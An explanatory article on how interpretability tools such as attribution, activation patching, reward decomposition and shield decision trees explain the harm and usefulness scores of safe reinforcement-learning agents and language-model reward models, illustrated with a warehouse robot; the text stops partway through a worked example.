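# Explaining why an AI system judged an action dangerous and why it judged it useful

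## Harm scores, usefulness scores and the tools that explain them

AI systems often have to weigh what an action would achieve against the damage it might do, and many put numbers on both. A harm score is a system's estimate of how dangerous an action or answer is, and a usefulness score is its estimate of how much the action or answer serves the task or the user. Explaining a score means finding out which parts of the input or the network produced it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have built many tools for this, and most of them work on any number a network outputs, whether it measures something good or bad.

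An imaginary warehouse robot carries bins from a loading dock to a packing station. It rates a shortcut through an aisle where people pick stock as both fast and dangerous, and goes the long way round. An operator asks for the reason behind each rating. The speed rating might come from the short distance or from the clear floor ahead. The danger rating might come from a person at the far end of the aisle, or from a strip of yellow tape that happened to be in view during most of the near-collisions in training, in which case the robot needs repair.

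Conflicts like this are common in research. In one navigation task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal. The action that best serves the task is therefore usually unsafe, and the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set.

### Where the two judgements sit

Robots of this kind often learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each time step $t$ the robot observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost $c_t$. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, set it to 1 when a safety violation occurs. For a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the expected discounted reward and the expected discounted cost are

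$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over runs of the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant events count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision of cost 1 a hundred steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the total. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest $J_R$ among those whose $J_C$ is at most a limit $d$.

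A critic is a network that predicts the future total of some signal from a state and an action. A reward critic predicts reward and a safety critic predicts harm or cost, so the robot's two ratings could be the outputs of two critics. In theory the two differ only in the signal they predict, but engineers build them differently, and safety critics vary in what they estimate. The critic in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) outputs the probability of a future failure, while Zhang and Guo predict a total cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a positive or negative number whose sign and size indicate whether the system is expected to stay safe over a fixed number of future steps.

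Critics described as separate may also share part of their network. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) feeds both critics from one encoder, the part of the network that turns the raw state into an internal summary, so a single internal feature can contribute to both scores. The critics may also score different actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, the penalty critic has the same architecture as the task critic, but it takes in the unsafe action that the policy proposed, while the task critic takes in the safe action that replaced it. An operator who asked for the reason behind each score would get answers about two different actions.

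To train a policy on both signals, engineers commonly fold them into one objective, called a Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the cost exceeds the limit and can fall again once the policy is cautious enough. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it "a learned price of constraint violation". Suppose the robot's policy earns 10 in reward and 3 in cost against a limit of 1. The objective is 6 at $\lambda = 2$ and 9.8 at $\lambda = 0.1$, although the estimate of harm is the same in both cases.

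Makers of language models face the same trade-off with text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model, a network trained on those preferences, learns to score answers. The usual training rule treats the probability that people prefer answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for a prompt $x$ as

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

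so that a gap of 1.8 points between two answers corresponds to a probability of about 86%. The language model then trains to produce answers that score well.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split this scheme in two. Their annotators ranked the same pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one of their examples, a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, and a full, well-organized answer ranks higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings. They also trained the cost model on a safe-or-unsafe label for every answer, which fixes its zero point so that harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below. The reward model has no fixed zero point because its training rule uses only differences between scores, so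 adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A cost of 2 therefore marks an answer as harmful, but a reward can only be interpreted by comparing it with other rewards.

The language-model version then follows the robot version. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as the average of $r-\lambda(c-d)$ over prompts and answers, where $r$ and $c$ are the two models' scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the language model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

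Other developers use one reward model for everything. Nadaf (2026) studies two of these with *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models. ArmoRM scores an answer on 19 objectives and combines the scores using weights that depend on the prompt. Skywork-Reward outputs a single number, so it has no separate harm score to explain. A researcher can only compare how it processes pairs of answers that differ in safety with how it processes pairs that differ in helpfulness.

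A combined score can also be a product. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward for GPT-5 that multiplies a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation ($s=0$) makes the reward zero however helpful the answer is. A drop in safety from 1 to 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.45 when $h$ is 0.9, but by only 0.05 when $h$ is 0.1.

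Finally, a language model in use may comply or refuse without producing a score. Any estimate of harm behind that decision is somewhere in its activations, the numbers that its layers pass along as it processes text. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that in an ordinary chat model the decision to comply or refuse must come before the first word, whereas a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought that influences the decision. Refusing a request also differs from judging it harmful. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) has models rate the harm of a request from 1 to 5 and separately predict whether they will refuse it.

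An AI model can do more than fully comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show an earlier OpenAI model, o3, fully answering a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics but refusing a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request. Their training for GPT-5 adds a third option, which is to give general guidance without the operational detail.

### Attribution, patching, probes and sparse autoencoders

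Attribution divides a model's output among its inputs or internal parts to show how much each contributed. Drawn over an image, the result is a saliency map. The method that takes the least compute uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes very slightly. It works poorly when the score is saturated. If the robot's danger rating has already levelled off near its maximum, a small change to the pixels that show the person barely moves it, so the map leaves the person dark. Removal methods make a bigger change, such as covering part of the image with a grey square, and measure how far the score moves. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that removing things one at a time misses effects that depend on several features together.

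Integrated gradients deal with saturation by starting from a baseline input $x'$, such as a picture of an empty aisle, and moving to the real input $x$ in small steps while adding up the gradients. Feature $i$ receives

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $f$ is the score. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the score of the real input and the score of the baseline. Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games and treat the features as players who join a team one by one. A feature's share is the average change in the score when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, already more than a million for 20, so in practice people mostly approximate.

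These methods can explain the same prediction differently even when none of them contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. They trace such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, above all how a method defines an "absent" feature. They also warn that most attributions are not causal claims.

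The same techniques work on a network's internal parts. In Nadaf's reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, which are the sum of what each layer added. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per layer component. But a component can contribute a lot and still be unnecessary, if other components would compensate for its removal.

Activation patching directly tests whether a rating depends on a particular component of the model. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, say an aisle with a person in it and the same aisle empty, and stores the activations. The researcher then reruns the model on the aisle with the person, but replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the empty aisle. If the danger rating drops sharply, it depended on that component. For reward models, Nadaf distinguishes two directions of the swap. Putting activations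 from the worse answer into the run on the better one tests whether a component is necessary for the high score, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient to restore that score. A drawback of patching is that the transplanted activation can leave the network in a state that no real input would produce.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A researcher could train one to tell, from the robot's activations alone, whether a person is in the aisle. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain this information, but the researcher has to intervene on them to find out whether the danger rating depends on it.

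A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, without anyone choosing in advance which properties to look for. The hope is that single features correspond to things a person can name. If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of activations, comparing a feature's direction with the score's weights shows whether the feature raises or lowers the score. In language models, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features for harm and features for refusal as two distinct sets. SAEs lose some information when they rewrite activations, so the features may not account for all of a score.

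### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what caused the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers must keep the two separate. They give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the other model made its decisions. They conclude that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need an explanation.

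This confusion is especially likely with danger ratings. People know what a dangerous aisle looks like, so a map that highlights the person immediately looks right, even if the score was based on the yellow tape. An operator may have weaker expectations about the speed rating and so may check its map more carefully.

A useful explanation has to pass a check that it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this of any such check, and cites the best-known example of failure, in which some explanation methods give the same output after a researcher randomizes the model's weights, so their output cannot reflect what the model learned. Passing one check does not make an explanation completely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, and that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for particular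 models, tasks and inputs.

### Possible causes of a difference

Suppose an auditor uses the same tool to explain both of the robot's scores, and the explanation of the danger rating is worse. It changes when nothing relevant has changed, or it fails a check that the explanation of the speed rating passes. Several things could produce this result, so the auditor cannot conclude from it that danger is harder to explain than usefulness.

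The concept of harm may itself make harm scores hard to explain simply. Dai and colleagues had annotators label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, so their cost model has to give high scores for 14 different kinds of reason. But answers can also be helpful in many ways, so usefulness may not be the simpler concept.

An explanation could also be unstable because the event being predicted is rare. If the robot has 50 collisions in a million trips, a base rate of 0.005%, its safety critic has 50 examples of what it is supposed to predict, while its reward critic has nearly a million deliveries. An unstable explanation might then reflect a poorly trained critic. A usefulness score for an equally rare bonus would have the same problem.

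The formula that produces a score also affects how strong its gradient map looks, which is easier to overlook. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a critic that estimates the probability that a course of action stays safe. Because these probabilities can be very small, the critic outputs $\sigma(z)^k$, where $z$ is the network's raw output and $k$ is a fixed whole number, set to 4 on the larger of two maps. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $k\,\sigma(z)^k(1-\sigma(z))$. With $k = 4$, it is about 0.32 when the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.5, and about 0.027 when that probability is 0.01. Other things being equal, a gradient map for the far more dangerous option would be roughly twelve times fainter because of the output formula, not because of anything about danger itself.

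Differences in training can have similar effects. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adds noise to the training of its reward critic to encourage exploration, but trains its cost critic without that noise and focuses it on the worst outcomes instead of the average one. Adding the noise to the cost critic too made cost estimates on one simulated robot fluctuate more and converge more slowly. An auditor who compared explanations of the two critics would therefore be comparing training methods as well as the concepts of reward and cost.

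Alternatively, the tool may be unreliable for both kinds of score. In the reward models that Nadaf examined, attribution poorly predicted what patching found on both helpfulness and safety pairs. Testing only the safety pairs could have made the problem look specific to safety.

To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to run the same tool on harm and usefulness scores that match in frequency, form and training, but hardly anyone has done so. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts the field's methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task, and has no separate class for harm or cost. Nadaf describes work on the internal mechanisms of reward models as "almost non-existent". His own library comes closest to a direct comparison, but its test of attribution against patching uses only one pair of answers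 for helpfulness and one for safety in each model.

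## Choosing what to explain: each score, their sum or the decision

An interpretability tool has to be applied to a number, and a robot that weighs usefulness against harm produces several: the usefulness score, the harm score, the weighted sum of the two, and the difference between the sums for two actions. Each has its own explanation, and an operator who wants one can easily get another by mistake.

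### The shortcut and the detour

Suppose the warehouse robot scores the shortcut 8 for usefulness and 0.30 for expected harm, and the detour 6 for usefulness and 0.02 for expected harm. It takes the route with the higher total, which is usefulness minus the multiplier $\lambda$ times expected harm. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) writes this total as $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$, where $Q_R$ is the reward critic's estimate and $Q_C$ is the cost critic's.

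| Multiplier | Total for the shortcut | Total for the detour | Route taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 − 5 × 0.30 = 6.5 | 6 − 5 × 0.02 = 5.9 | shortcut |
| 10 | 8 − 10 × 0.30 = 5.0 | 6 − 10 × 0.02 = 5.8 | detour |

The totals are equal when $8-0.30\lambda=6-0.02\lambda$, so the robot switches at $\lambda=2/0.28$, or about 7.1.

The shortcut's harm estimate is 0.30 in both rows. Whether the person at the far end of the aisle or the yellow tape produced that number, the robot's choice of route did not affect it. The operator can therefore answer "Why is the shortcut dangerous?" by explaining that one output, without knowing which route the robot took. Answering "Why did the robot not take the shortcut?" also requires the shortcut's usefulness, both of the detour's scores and the multiplier. If a blocked door cut the detour's usefulness to 3, the robot would take the shortcut even with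 a multiplier of 10 (5.0 against 2.8), although the shortcut would be exactly as dangerous as before.

Running a tool on the total does not explain the separate usefulness and harm scores, because an input's effects on them can cancel. With most attribution methods, an input's share of the total is its share of usefulness minus $\lambda$ times its share of harm. Suppose a stretch of clear floor adds 1 to usefulness and 0.1 to harm, because the robot drives faster over it. If $\lambda$ is 10, the floor's share of the total is zero, and the operator would wrongly conclude that neither score depended on it.

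The multiplier needs an explanation too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training rule,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the policy's expected cost is 3 against a limit of 1 and $\eta$ is 0.5, each update adds 1, and three updates take the multiplier from 5 to 8, past the switching point. But the expected cost covers everything the robot does. Near-collisions at the loading dock could raise the multiplier enough to change the robot's route through the aisle, and no saliency map of the aisle would show the reason. The step size matters as well, since *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* reports that methods of this kind are sensitive to it.

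An experiment in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how much can depend on the multiplier. The researchers trained policies for a simulated drone with five fixed multipliers. With a cost limit of 5, reward fell from 0.90 to 0.39 across the range, while normalized cost fell from 18.18 to 0 (anything up to 1 counted as safe). The two most cautious policies both had a cost of 0, but one earned a reward of 0.47 and the other 0.39. The multiplier would explain the second policy's lower reward better than the danger would. In the warehouse example, only the multiplier changes. Here, retraining with a new multiplier produces a new policy, whose harm estimates may differ too.

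Some recent methods let the multiplier vary from state to state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate network to produce the multiplier. Two aisles with identical harm and usefulness scores could then lead to different choices, and the operator would also have to explain a third network.

A useful answer to "why not?" identifies the alternative and its drawbacks. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) applies this idea to a planner for an indoor robot that balances travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. The system looks for the best plan that improves one of these by a set amount. It then fills in a template with what that plan would improve, what it would make worse, and a statement that the gain is not worth the loss. In one example, the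 robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. In a user experiment, these explanations significantly improved people's ability to judge whether the robot's plan was the best one for their own preferences.

For the warehouse robot, the filled-in template would show that the shortcut adds 2 points of usefulness and 0.28 of expected harm, a bad trade at the current multiplier. It would not show the operator where the 0.28 comes from.

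### Splitting the reward into named parts

Usefulness and harm are themselves totals of many things. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, take them apart before training starts. An engineer splits the reward into named types, so that $R(s,a)=\sum_c R_c(s,a)$. In the warehouse the types might be delivery time, battery use, injury to people and damage to stock, with the last two entering as penalties. The agent learns a separate value estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ for each type and takes the action with the highest sum. To explain why it prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, one subtracts part by part:

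$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2).$$

Suppose the detour's advantage over the shortcut, with a multiplier of 10, splits into +2.3 for people, +0.5 for stock, −1.7 for time and −0.3 for battery. These add up to 0.8, the gap between 5.8 and 5.0. The full list becomes tedious when there are many types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages total 2.0, so the 2.3 for people is enough. The explanation also includes the main disadvantages that this set outweighs, in this case time. The operator reads that the detour is safer for people and that this outweighs the delay.

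The bars in such a chart show harm after weighting. With a multiplier of 5, the bar for people would shrink from 2.3 to 1.15, although the robot's estimate of the danger to people had not changed. To see that estimate, an operator has to divide the bar's value by the multiplier.

The choice of parts also limits what the chart can explain. If the engineer makes "harm" a single part, the chart can't show harm to a person separately from harm to a pallet. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model splits the reward into parts, using the code of an existing reward function and a short description of the system. This saves labour, but the names of the parts then depend on how the language model interprets the code.

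How the agent learns the parts matters even more. An earlier method called HRA trains each part as though the agent would from then on pursue that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, where the agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. They found the cause in the decomposed estimates. The gold estimate was calculated as if the agent would fetch the gold next, and the treasure estimate as if it would take the treasure next. Taking the treasure would end the game, so any move that kept the game going, such as walking into the wall, appeared to earn both. A harm part trained this way would be calculated as if the robot did nothing but avoid harm after its next move, so it would tend to understate the danger of what the robot actually goes on to do.

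Their own method updates every part using the action that is best for the sum. They proved that each part converges to its correct value under the best policy when the estimates are stored in a table. In the grid world, the neural-network version came close to the true values, while HRA's estimates stayed far from them.

The same researchers used decomposition on a simulated lunar lander, which receives −100 for crashing, +100 for landing safely, and small "shaping" rewards that guide it during learning. Near the landing pad, the minimal explanations contained the shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad. The crash penalty, which one would expect to matter most there, hardly influenced the decisions, even though the lander flew safely. An explanation of its crash estimate alone, however accurate, would not have shown why it chose its actions.

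Separate parts also allow a simple check, because a part that can only bring penalties should never have a positive estimate. HRA gave some of these parts very large positive estimates. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the optimizer, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. They doubt that anyone would have noticed the error from the total alone.

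### What people learned from reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of such charts on 124 people, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. They followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. At each decision the agent had to attack one of four quadrants, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damaging friendly units. The agent used six networks, one for each type of reward, including damage to friendly forts.

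Some participants saw reward bars for each possible action, some saw saliency maps, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Anderson and colleagues made a map for each bar by altering objects in the game, such as removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the bar's value changed. The bars showed the agent's prediction for each type of reward, and the maps showed which objects affected that prediction.

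Participants predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it, and at the end they described in writing how the agent worked. The group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars wrote better descriptions than people who had not (p = 0.0123). The advantage for people who had seen saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.0858).

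More information helped people describe the agent in general but sometimes made them worse at predicting its next move. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined.

The agent also overestimated how much its attacks would harm friendly units. Its bars for this damage were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, although after training it apparently never attacked a friend if it had another choice. It had learned these values while making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friends, and the estimates still included those accidents after exploration stopped. The bars displayed the mistaken estimates correctly. Only 8 participants noticed the error, all of whom had seen reward bars. Usefulness estimates learned this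 way would also be off, but the error is probably worse for harm, because random exploration keeps producing harmful moves that a well-trained agent avoids.

Later studies in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) support using bars to help people identify what an agent prefers. The studies analysed answers from 127 people about a driving game and 159 about Pacman. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who saw bars identified its preferences correctly 44% or 55% of the time, depending on which scenes they saw, compared with 18% or 26% for those who did not see bars. In the driving game, bars did not make people more confident or satisfied.

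The driving study is weak evidence about harm. It showed bars for the three positive rewards but not for the crash penalty, so participants learned about the agent's goals and nothing about its estimate of danger. Septon and colleagues also trained their agents with HRA, whose parts may not match what the agent does.

### Policy graphs and safety shields

Reward bars put harm on the same chart as everything else. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, argue that this does not suit safe reinforcement learning, where safety often has its own objective or even its own policy. Their method trains a task critic and a risk critic for an existing policy and adds both estimates to a graph of the agent's behaviour. Each node represents a group of similar states, with a description in words and the average of each estimate, and each arrow represents an action. If the agent has a separate safety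 policy that takes over when the risk is too high, the graph also labels each arrow a "task decision" or a "safety decision".

The label answers "why not?" fairly directly, because it shows that the safety policy chose the action. For "why dangerous?", the graph gives only a number and a description of the situation. A user can see that risk is high in a region, but not whether the risk critic responds to the obstacle there or to something that merely tends to be nearby.

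Shefin and colleagues also measured how closely the graph's estimates matched the values from the agent's policy. Theirs is one of the few studies to apply the same measure to harm and usefulness. In a navigation task, the normalized error was higher for risk than for task reward in all five agents. The gap was smallest for an agent with a separate safety policy (33.2% for risk and 32.6% for reward) and largest for the agent that used the method from *Learning to be Safe* (62.8% for risk and 25.6% for reward). The paper's introduction reports a risk error below 33.5%, but only one of the five agents had an error that low.

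They suggest that the largest gap arose because this agent learned task and safety jointly. Averaging could also have caused it. If risk is close to zero in most states and jumps next to an obstacle, averaging over a group of states flattens the jump, while a reward that changes smoothly with distance to the goal loses less detail. The gap would then come from the shape of the risk score, and averaging would distort a usefulness score of the same shape just as much.

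Showing a harm score next to a usefulness score apparently does not explain either one. The paper's user study had 270 participants, 30 for each combination of three explanation types and three agents. They watched videos of an agent and answered questions about what it would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. For agents under attack without a safety mechanism, people who saw only the two critics' numbers answered 48% correctly, while those who saw the graph answered 60% correctly, with or without the numbers. For agents with a safety mechanism, people answered 77% correctly with the graph and numbers and 69% with the numbers alone. The paper's tables conflict about the graph alone in that case, so it is unclear how much the numbers added. When participants had to pick the safer of two agents, only 40% of one group with numbers alone chose correctly, compared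 with the 50% expected from guessing.

A shield is a component that blocks any action whose risk exceeds a limit, however useful the action is. If the warehouse robot had a shield with a limit of 0.10 on expected harm, it would never take the shortcut, whatever the multiplier. "Why not?" would then have the same answer as "why dangerous?", apart from the choice of limit.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain a shield's decisions with decision trees, which are series of simple yes-or-no tests. Their method needs a world model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. From it they calculate the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$, looking $h$ steps ahead:

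$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1).$$

The risk of each next state $s'$ is the probability of a safety violation if the agent takes the safest available actions from there on. This assumption is deliberate, because the question is whether the agent could still avoid harm after this action. HRA makes a similar assumption by accident, with misleading results.

In their example, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the driver wants to know why the vehicle isn't allowed to keep its speed. One tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are safe and others are not, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A second tree shows that only braking is safe, because the distance is below 5 metres. If the driver asks for more explanation, a tree of possible futures shows that keeping the speed takes the vehicle to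 position 5, where even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

This explains why the risk is high by naming the conditions that matter and showing the harm that would follow. It does not show how far the risk exceeds the limit, because the method stops adding futures to the tree once their combined probability passes the limit. For example, on a slippery grid with holes, the tree for a blocked move north contains futures that end in a hole, and their combined probability is 0.08. This exceeds the limit of 0.075, but the full risk of the move could be higher.

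The trees are also much smaller than the shield. For a three-lane highway, the shield is a lookup table of size 232,216, while the tree that classifies situations has 57 nodes and the trees that explain permitted actions have about 45 on average. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by size and have not yet tested the trees on people. The explanation also depends on the world model, so if the model omits people who step out from behind shelves, the trees will omit them too.

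Danger is easier to explain than usefulness in this system, the reverse of what one might expect from the results on xSRL. This is because the engineers calculated danger from an explicit model and usefulness (the reward) with an ordinary neural network, though they could have done it the other way round.

### Written lists of harms and benefits

Some reward models, such as ArmoRM, keep several objectives apart for text. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, instead have language models write out the harms and benefits in words. They first released the system in 2024 and built it with models of that time. Given a user's request, one model lists who might come to harm if an AI answered it, through what action and with what effect, and labels each effect with its likelihood, severity and immediacy. A second model does the same for benefits. A formula with 28 weights then combines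 the lists into a harmfulness score:

$$H=\sum_{\text{effects}}\gamma\,W_{\text{action}}\,W_{\text{likelihood}}\,W_{\text{severity}}\,W_{\text{immediacy}}.$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts benefits and delayed effects, benefits count as negative, and a total above zero marks the request as unsafe.

The request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" scores −0.05, just on the safe side. Its three largest harms are all forms of deception and contribute 0.21, 0.07 and 0.07. The largest benefits, such as helping organizations teach their customers about scams, contribute −0.13 each. If a stricter company raised the weight on deception by a fifth, these three harms alone would add 0.07 to the score, enough to classify the request as unsafe. As with the robot's multiplier, this would change the decision without changing the list of harms.

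Benefits have little influence on the result. After Li and colleagues fitted the weights to requests labelled safe or unsafe, a benefit counted only 7.59% as much as a comparable harm. On one benchmark, shuffling the harm information lowered the system's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect) from 90.9 to 78.6, while shuffling the benefit information lowered it only to 89.9. Li and colleagues suggest that the people or models who labelled the training requests gave too little thought to benefits. The low weight on benefits may therefore reflect the labels more than any general truth about harm and usefulness.

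The system fully explains how the score follows from the lists, but not why the language model listed a particular harm or rated it likely. Most of the judgement is made in those listing and rating steps. Li and colleagues describe a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under one year old, where the system failed to list the physical harm to the babies. A reader can at least spot such a gap in the written list, but not from a score alone. Li and colleagues also warn that adding up harms and benefits is not enough for safe decisions, because some values may not be comparable.

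When people checked the lists, agreement on whether an effect was plausible was similar for harms (54.4%) and benefits (56.1%). Agreement was higher for harms on likelihood (73.4% against 65.9%) and severity (70.0% against 59.8%). In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, these ratings measure plausibility, so they cannot show whether the model's reasons for its labels were clearer for harms than for benefits.

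## Computing an attribution for each score

How well an attribution method explains a score depends largely on the shape of the function that computes the score. Three scores, each with two inputs, show where the methods agree and where some fail.

### The four formulas

Let $f$ be the score, $x$ the input to explain and $x'$ a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of whatever might have caused the score. The gradient for input $i$ is $\partial f/\partial x_i$. It is a rate, so people often multiply it by $x_i-x_i'$ to get an amount. Removal sets one input to its baseline value and measures how far the score drops:

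$$R_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_i\text{ replaced by }x_i').$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient over the points $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ on the straight line from the baseline $x'$ ($\alpha=0$) to the input $x$ ($\alpha=1$), then multiplies component $i$ of the average by $x_i-x_i'$.

Shapley values need a score for every subset $S$ of the inputs. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, $v(S)$ is the score when the inputs in $S$ have their real values and all others have their baseline values. With $n$ inputs in a set $N$, input $i$ receives

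$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

For two inputs $a$ and $b$ and a baseline of zero, this becomes

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12\big[f(a,0)-f(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(a,b)-f(0,b)\big].$$

The first bracket is what $a$ adds on its own, and the second is the removal value of $a$. Baseline Shapley values always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, as integrated gradients do, but gradients and removal values often don't.

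### A usefulness score that is a weighted sum

Suppose the warehouse robot rates the usefulness of the shortcut as $u=3a+4b$, where $a$ is the number of minutes saved and $b$ is the fraction of the floor that is clear. With $a=2$ and $b=0.5$, the score is 8. The gradients are 3 and 4, which makes the clear floor look more important. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 for the minutes saved and 2 for the clear floor, so the minutes saved contribute more to the score.

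The other three methods give 6 and 2 directly. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the score by 6 points, and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 2. The gradient is constant along the path from the baseline, so integrating it changes nothing, and each input adds the same amount regardless of which is added first. A harm score of this form would be just as easy to explain.

### A harm score that needs two conditions together

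Now let $a=1$ mean that a person is in the aisle and $b=1$ that the robot is moving at full speed. The harm score is

$$h=\sigma\big(20(ab-0.5)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the preference formula for reward models. With both conditions present, $h=\sigma(10)=0.99995$. If either is missing, $h=\sigma(-10)=0.00005$.

The gradient for $a$ is $20\,b\,h(1-h)$, or about 0.0009, and the gradient for $b$ is the same. The score is saturated, so a gradient map would be almost blank.

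Removing either the person or the speed lowers the robot's score by about 1.0. Both numbers are correct, since either change would make the situation safe, but they add up to twice the score and so can't be shares of it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign about 0.5 to each input.

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total. This harm score rises almost entirely around $\alpha=0.7$. With five evenly spaced steps, each input gets 0.30 and the total is 0.61, which should alert the operator that something is wrong. With twenty steps, each input gets 0.50.

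Another remedy for saturation is to explain the number that goes into $\sigma$. The gradient of $20(ab-0.5)$ is 20 for each input, so the near-zero gradients came entirely from $\sigma$, which squeezes the output between 0 and 1.

### A harm score where either hazard is enough

In a different aisle, $a=1$ means that a person is present and $b=1$ that a stack of pallets is about to fall. Either one makes the aisle dangerous:

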